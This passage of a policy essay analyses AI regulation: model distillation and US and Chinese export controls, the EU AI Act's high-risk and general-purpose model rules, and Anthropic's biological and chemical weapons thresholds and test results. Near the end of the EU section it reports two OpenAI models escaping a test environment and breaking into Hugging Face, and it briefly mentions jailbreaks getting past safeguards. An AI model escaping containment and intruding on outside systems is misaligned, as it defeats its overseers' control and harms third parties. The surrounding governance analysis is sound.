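DeepSeek demonstrated how well this works with its own models in January 2025. It trained a small model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1. This training did not require access to R1's weights. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a well-known American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers.

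Distillation also undermines compute thresholds. A strong model may have taken $10^{26}$ operations to train, but a weaker model distilled from it needs far fewer, so the weaker model can be well below the limit and still have much of the ability the limit was meant to control.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using around 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

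Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American companies routinely distil their own models and the practice is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. The dispute is about permission, much like the dispute over what makes a program spyware. It is less clear how much China has gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

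### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Its Ministry of Commerce invited public comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before transferring any of these technologies abroad.

China's draft export rules combine thresholds based on model size, capability, training data and intended use. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) reports that China could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size. The draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for national defence.

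Other entries are defined by a harm. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, China would ban the export of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code, but only restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. One model often does both, so these entries don't neatly separate attack from defence.

The number of parameters is an even cruder measure than training compute. A developer can stay below a parameter threshold by training a smaller model for longer, or by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia stopped at a TPP of 2,368. The alternative test of world-leading capability might cover such a model, but exporters could not apply that test by counting parameters.

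The exemptions resemble the American ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. Xinhua also lists apps, websites and small versions that run on a user's device as exempt. The controls also exclude technology that is already public, and a company that wants to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence.

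| | US weights rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main number | More than $10^{26}$ training operations | 2 trillion parameters or more |
| Sending a copy of a covered closed model abroad | Licence for most countries | Licence, sometimes automatic |
| Access over the internet | Not covered | Not covered |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered |

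China has good commercial reasons for these choices, because its companies win foreign users by publishing models and selling access to them. But a foreign developer could distil a restricted Chinese model through the exempt interface, or download a published one. Both governments wrote rules that protect the weights file, but much of what they wanted to protect can get out in other ways.

### The case for a crude number

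Defenders of numerical limits mostly accept that the limits are crude. An American official said in 2023 that the two parameters in the revised chip rule set "a bright line", according to Export Compliance Daily. China's commerce ministry makes the same argument in answers to reporters published by ifeng, saying that specific technical indicators give companies a clear boundary and make the policy easier to carry out. This clarity is an advantage over the intrusion-software rule, because Nvidia always knew which chips it could sell.

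Clear limits are easy to design around, as Nvidia showed three times, but they work better for chips than for software. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and smugglers have to get heavy hardware past customs officers, while anyone can copy a file of weights. Each redesign also left Chinese buyers with a weaker chip. The H800 had slower connections between chips, and the H20 did arithmetic at about a seventh of the speed.

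The strongest evidence that the controls slow China down comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its technical report attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute than the leading closed models used. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers consumed most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research.

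Estimates of Chinese chip production agree with the developers at DeepSeek and Alibaba. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's output in 2025 would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% by 2027. Both sources favour export controls, but the developers had no motive to support them.

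Chinese officials caused part of the shortage by turning away H20s that the US was willing to sell. The controls may also have pushed Chinese companies to invest in Huawei and learn to train models cheaply, so the controls' long-run effect could be smaller than these figures suggest.

A shortage of chips also limits some kinds of harm much more than others. It restricts how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many copies of a model they can operate, which matters for an army that wants AI in everything from logistics to drones. It does much less to prevent access to a single dangerous ability. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one copy of a model, and a model the size of V3 runs on one or two servers.

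## "High-risk" uses in the EU AI Act

American chip controls restrict a country's AI developers whatever they are working on. Under the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, by contrast, a system's legal status would depend on what its maker sold it for, and hardly at all on how capable it was. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models before the EU published the Act in July 2024. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

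### Sorting AI by its purpose

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into three main groups. It banned a few practices, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict requirements for high-risk systems. It placed no new requirements on almost all other systems, apart from some transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, if the product already needs an outside inspection. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, the list includes software that prices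 life or health insurance but not software that prices car insurance.

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes Article 3, which defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

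This resembles the purpose criterion for chemical weapons, except that officials mainly read what the seller has written instead of measuring quantities. That is much easier to check but gives the seller some control over the result.

The approach works well for software with one job, such as a tool for screening CVs, because the company selling it can hardly deny what it is for. Legislators decided in advance which uses were risky. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls this an abstract risk assessment. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use is at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the annex's eight existing areas.

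A general chat model doesn't fit this scheme because its developer may not describe any particular use. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that generative AI differs from the systems the drafters had in mind because it isn't built for a specific context and is so easy to use that people adopt it on an enormous scale. They proposed treating it as a general-risk category of its own, with regular monitoring of systemic risks. Claire Boine and David Rolnick made a similar complaint in a 2023 paper subtitled "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

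### How general-purpose models got their own rules

The Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament added it and tried several solutions.

In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested exempting general-purpose systems until someone gave them a purpose the Act covered. That would have placed the whole burden of compliance on the companies that build products from them. The Council had reversed this approach by 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its new text applied adapted high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid these requirements if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses and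 it did this in good faith.

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer criticised this version in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). Since people can use a large model for almost anything in Annex III, its developer would have to analyse and reduce the risks of every possible use, including many that would never happen. They thought few developers except the largest could afford this. They wanted regulators to focus on actual high-risk applications, but accepted that some duties, such as those on discrimination, could apply to the developer.

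Parliament's June 2023 version put duties on the developers of "foundation models" regardless of how the models were used. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and favoured codes of conduct. The December 2023 compromise set two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

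These duties are separate from the high-risk rules, and one company can be subject to both. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product that people use, such as a chat assistant. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that different companies can provide the model and the system.

### When a use counts as high-risk

The Commission published its draft guidelines on Article 6 in May 2026. They aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. Their examples on employment show how finely a rule about uses can distinguish between tasks that need much the same ability:

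| Task for an AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants for an employer | Yes | It affects who gets the job |
| Rank vacancies for a jobseeker | No | The jobseeker controls it, outside the selection process |
| Write a job description from a recruiter's list of qualifications | No | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Write a job description and choose the qualifications | Yes | It affects who can apply successfully |
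| Schedule interviews | No | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |

The exemptions come from Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk rules if it does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
2. It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a human properly reviews the matter.
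4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

None of these four conditions applies if the system profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their likely performance at work. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule it and impose penalties. According to the European Commission, nobody separately assesses whether a qualifying system is dangerous, so the four conditions are proxies for low risk.

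Human approval doesn't take a system off the list. A ranking tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter can override every score, because the override doesn't change what the tool is for. Under the UN experts' draft on autonomous weapons, human approval does take a system out of scope, which is why the draft would exclude Lavender. The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. The Commission also treats linked systems as one if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless.

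For general-purpose AI, the most important part of the draft is paragraph 12. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it was previously unsettled whether a provider could avoid high-risk status through its own description of a system, and welcomes the draft as clarification. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and says it "may set a high bar" for their providers.

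Existing terms of use may not meet this standard. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for instance, forbade automating high-stakes decisions about employment "without human review". That permits ranking applicants if a person checks the result, but human review does not change whether a use is high-risk under the Act.

Paragraph 12 largely revives the Council's text of December 2022. It has the same weakness, because two identical chat models could have different legal status if one company marketed its model more carefully than the other.

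### A small firm ranks its applicants

Suppose a 30-person firm receives 200 applications for a bookkeeping job, and the office manager wants an AI model to pick the best 20. The Act lists this use as high-risk and no exemption applies, so someone should have a provider's duties. Who has them depends on how the firm accesses the model and what the developer has written about it.

| Situation | Provider of the high-risk system | What the firm owes |
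|---|---|---|
| The firm buys a recruitment tool that a software company built on the model | The software company | A deployer's duties |
| The firm uses a chat assistant that the developer advertises for any office task | The developer, under the draft guidelines | A deployer's duties |
| The developer clearly rules out hiring, but the firm sets up the assistant as its ranking tool | The firm, under Article 25 | Both sets of duties |
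| The developer clearly rules out hiring, but the manager pastes the CVs into a chat once | Unsettled | Unsettled |

A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation. The provider has much heavier duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, test accuracy, write technical documentation, design the system so that humans can oversee it, and declare that it conforms to the Act.

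Article 25 can move those duties to the firm. The official text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, applies to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", in a way that makes it high-risk. An earlier version, described in CMS's *AI Act* (2023), covered changes to the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, so it would not have covered a chat assistant.

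When a firm becomes the new provider of a system, the original developer must normally help it by supplying documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion therefore makes the firm the provider and relieves the developer of the duty to help, so the firm has to vouch for training data it has never seen.

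Article 25 also requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. This could help the firm, but the firm has little bargaining power against a large AI developer, and even less if it has just broken the developer's terms.

When the manager pastes in the CVs, the high-risk duties may apply to no one. The European Commission distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is outside the intended purpose by definition. If the manager has merely misused the assistant, then arguably nobody has modified its purpose, so no high-risk system exists and neither company owes any of the duties above. One could also argue that the firm changed the purpose by using the assistant this way. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels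 think tank CERRE, warns that repurposing can move a system from one risk tier to another.

Equality and data protection law would still protect the applicants, because they apply whatever tool an employer uses. But an applicant who doesn't know that a chat model ranked the CVs has little reason to complain.

Training the model further on the firm's past hiring decisions would not make the firm a provider of the *model*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the further training would have to use about a third of the compute used to train the original. If the firm trained DeepSeek-V3 on 5 million tokens of old applications, it would use about $6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 5 \times 10^6 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A third of V3's original training compute is about a million times more. The firm could therefore train the model to reproduce the biases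 in its past decisions without taking on any of the duties in the Act's chapter on models.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. On that basis, the developer should keep some responsibility for the ranking because it controls the model and can foresee that employers will use it this way, even though the firm gets most of the benefit.

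### Systemic risk and the four named harms

The Act's rules for general-purpose models start from capability instead of purpose. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

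Since such capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that meeting any one of the conditions is enough. This flexibility matters because DeepSeek-V3, for example, took only about a third of $10^{25}$ operations to train, and critics have many other objections to using compute as a measure.

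A model must also be general-purpose, which the Act describes as displaying "significant generality". *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) suggests four ways to judge this: how many distinct tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether it can do tasks it wasn't trained for. The final Act doesn't specify a test.

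The omission could exclude the kind of model that worries biosecurity experts. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, meets or exceeds many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but finds the Act ambiguous about whether a biological model is general enough to count. If ESM3 isn't, its provider has none of the duties for systemic risk, however useful the model might be to someone designing a toxin.

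The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to carry out such an attack, or makes an attack much worse.
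- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk they find, they define tiers, mostly by capability, and decide which tiers are acceptable. They must also assign responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets as four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the controls work.

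The Code therefore brings back harm categories. Training compute or a Commission decision determines which models the rules cover, but every signatory must look for the four named harms, and capability thresholds determine much of what happens next. Unlike Annex III, which exempts any use it does not list, the Code says providers should also look for risks beyond its four. This resembles the general prohibition behind the chemical weapons schedules, but it is much weaker because it depends first on the developer deciding that an unlisted risk is systemic.

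Naming a risk in the Code probably makes a real difference. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. Three months later, the Code listed harmful manipulation, and OpenAI signed it. By contrast, the first draft of the Code, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider.

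### Whether discrimination needs a rule about uses

Defenders of Annex III can reply that it is the right place to address discrimination. No capability test could separate a model that discriminates against applicants from one that doesn't, because both can read and compare CVs. The harm arises when an employer relies on the comparison. A rule about uses can therefore require checks when someone's job is at stake without imposing them on a student who wants help with a CV. The European Commission justifies the rule by pointing to employers' power over applicants and the effect of recruitment on their livelihoods, neither of which depends on how advanced the software is.

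This argument is convincing about which activities need checking, but weaker about who should check them. Suppose that 20 of the invented firm's 200 applicants have foreign-sounding names. If the model were fair and everyone equally qualified, the shortlist of 20 would include two of them on average. But even a random shortlist would include one or none about 38% of the time, so the firm would learn almost nothing about bias from seeing so few.

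The developer could test for bias by swapping the names on thousands of CVs and comparing the scores. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this in 2024 with three language models that match CVs to job descriptions. Across more than three million comparisons, the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. A developer that finds such a bias can correct it for every employer at once.

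Some of the harm also appears only across many employers. If a well-qualified applicant applies to ten firms, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same model, and it gives her CV the same bad score each time, the chance is 20%. Each firm's ranking tool is equally accurate in both cases, so checking each tool separately would not reveal the difference.

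That looks a lot like a harm that spreads through the products built on a model. The case for a use-based rule is therefore strongest if the developer also has to test for discrimination, which is roughly what Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed. The Act allows this, since a developer could identify discrimination as an additional systemic risk, but it isn't one of the four systemic risks that signatories to the Code must address.

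### What applied in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties in the example applied yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, European Union, 2026). Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The main reasons given in the regulation are that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. European Parliament Research counts only one finished standard for high-risk AI by October 2026. By March, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervision, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the Act (高, 2026).

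The Omnibus kept the basic method of classifying systems by intended purpose. It simplified registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3) but still requires it. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive supervision of most systems whose model and product come from the same company or group. The AI Office would supervise the chat assistant, while a national authority would supervise the small firm.

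The classification guidelines were still a draft, but the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

The rules for models are further along. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff.

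The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fine against a model provider had become public by early December.

An incident in July shows why the EU needed rules for models as well as uses. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. No customer was using the models for anything in Annex III, so the high-risk rules would not have applied. The Code's list does include both loss of control and cyber offence. But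 the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so a similar incident with an unreleased model could fall outside the rules.

The Omnibus also introduced a ban that doesn't rely on intended purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if its provider sells it as a general image tool. Providers may still develop the underlying ability. Users break the rule only if they use a system to generate such material.

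This division of responsibility suits general-purpose AI better than most of the Act does. The provider is responsible for outcomes it can foresee and prevent, and the user is responsible for the purpose they use the system for. A similar rule for hiring would be harder to write because nobody can tell from one ranked list of candidates whether the model discriminated, whereas a filter can often detect a forbidden image.

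## Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess whether their models make chemical or biological attacks easier, but they write their own thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written its own since September 2023, when it published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of the policy, which show how a company treats a harm-based threshold as its models approach it.

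### The 2023 policy and its safety levels

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, which might give information about bioweapons that a search engine wouldn't, but were too unreliable to be much use. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

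Anthropic's policy was meant to address events that a model directly causes and that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic must have meant to include attacks by a terrorist who follows a model's advice, even though a strict reading would exclude them, because bioweapons were the first risk it planned to test for. It said that broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect role were important but outside the policy's scope.

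The policy also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so Anthropic could not justify a dangerous model by comparing it with a rival's. This prevents what the Frontier Model Forum later described as "risk creep", in which each new model seems harmless compared with the previous one.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards weren't ready for a model's AI Safety Level (ASL), and to define tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

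The 2023 wording gave no way to decide how large an increase in risk was "substantial". In October 2024 Anthropic introduced named capability thresholds and stopped fixing its tests in advance, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Instead, it would have to argue from the available evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the main weapons threshold, CBRN-3, as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background. "Significantly" is no more exact than "substantial", but this version specifies who would receive the help.

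### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. That rule determined how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025.

In one test, Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. This did not show that the model had crossed CBRN-3, but Anthropic could not rule it out, so it switched on its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

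I think this is the policy's clearest success, because the company made real sacrifices even though it wasn't sure its model had crossed the threshold.

 
Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers in the first place.

But Anthropic had loosened the policy twice in the two months before the release. On 31 March it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger behind CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to allow this.

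The new protections also had a large gap. The threshold had required the right safeguards, but Anthropic did not fully apply them for eleven months. The classifiers failed to cover contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. About 50,000 people took part in the unfiltered conversations, which were labeled for internal use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

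### Version 3.0 and the reworded thresholds

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It said that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as its example. Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, so Anthropic had no strong argument that the risk was high either. Slower studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

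Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had the same problem. The company admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

This uncertainty undermined one of the policy's aims, which was to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. A company can't make that case well if it isn't sure whether its own model has crossed the threshold. The higher safety levels also required protections that Anthropic doubted it could provide alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

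Anthropic therefore dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the strictest security is only recommended. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the old promise had an exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards, and that Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

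Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and sets two thresholds for the rest, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which even experts would struggle to develop.

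CB-1 has kept its wording since February, and it closely follows CBRN-3. The threshold for more advanced weapons work has changed much more:

| Version | Who would get the help | What the model must be able to do | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources | Substantially improve their weapons development | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
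| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons and use them | Chemical and biological, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Chemical and biological, with potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

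The other recent versions did not change CB-2. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 mainly revised the threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, more say over outside reviews.

Footnotes make the May 2026 wording fairly precise. A well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide have the specialist skills it would need. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it doesn't change as models improve.

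The new wording is also narrower in one respect. A model that makes every member of an expert team twice as fast but can't replace any of them would probably "significantly help" the team, as version 3.0 required, but would not cross the threshold in version 3.3. But version 3.3 covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, which version 3.0 did not.

### How Anthropic tests for CB-1 and CB-2

No company can ethically find out whether its model leads to a working weapon, so every test is a proxy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, describes the tests for Claude Mythos 5. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, but Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

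The automated tests produced these results:

| Test | Relevant threshold | Score Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | CB-1 | Success for all 10 pathogens by at least one method | 2 of 10 |
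| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Reached on both parts |
| Predicting whether altered viral shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Reached |

These scores had little influence on the CB-1 decision. Mythos 5 fell short on one virology task and on DNA screening, but Anthropic still treated it as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic had been unable to rule out CB-1 for weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to rule it out for Mythos 5. On one of the virology tasks, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor because it gave shorter answers that skipped steps the graders wanted to see.

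Trials with people come closer to measuring uplift. In summer 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks and, when the results were pooled, was an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it. Results like these help explain why Anthropic calls the evidence ambiguous.

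The trial suggests that a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices using 2025 models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to the need for such skill. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is a good reason not to assume that amateurs always fail, but one determined bomb-maker is weak evidence about how well most novices would do with a virus.

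Anthropic's own trials of Mythos 5 were much smaller. In chemistry, seven PhD chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The model provided significant uplift, but it made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones. In biology, five teams of three people, each including a PhD biologist, planned catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

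The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Six PhD biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist had produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

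Anthropic concluded that the model might let generalists replace world-leading specialists on at least some tasks. If specialist knowledge gave no advantage, non-specialists would take both top places with probability $\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = 20\%$, so the result is consistent with that conclusion. But six teams are too few to rule out an advantage for specialists. And because all the teams had the model, the exercise can't show how large the gap between specialists and non-specialists would have been without it.

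### Why Anthropic put Mythos 5 below CB-2

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, mainly because the model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgement. It would notice a flaw in a user's plan and carry out the plan anyway. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because models tend to do worse in real work, and getting the best out of them still takes a lot of expertise.

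Anthropic nevertheless concluded that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it might already replace top experts in a few areas. Anthropic therefore added new classifiers for advanced biology to Fable 5 and began a trusted access programme for researchers.

These are much the same protections that Anthropic planned for a model above CB-2. Its policy calls for safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 that cover a wider range of uses, and for advice to policymakers about the most worrying threats. It only recommends that the industry protect against theft by well-resourced attackers. This matters because Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not believe that states were making this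 a priority.

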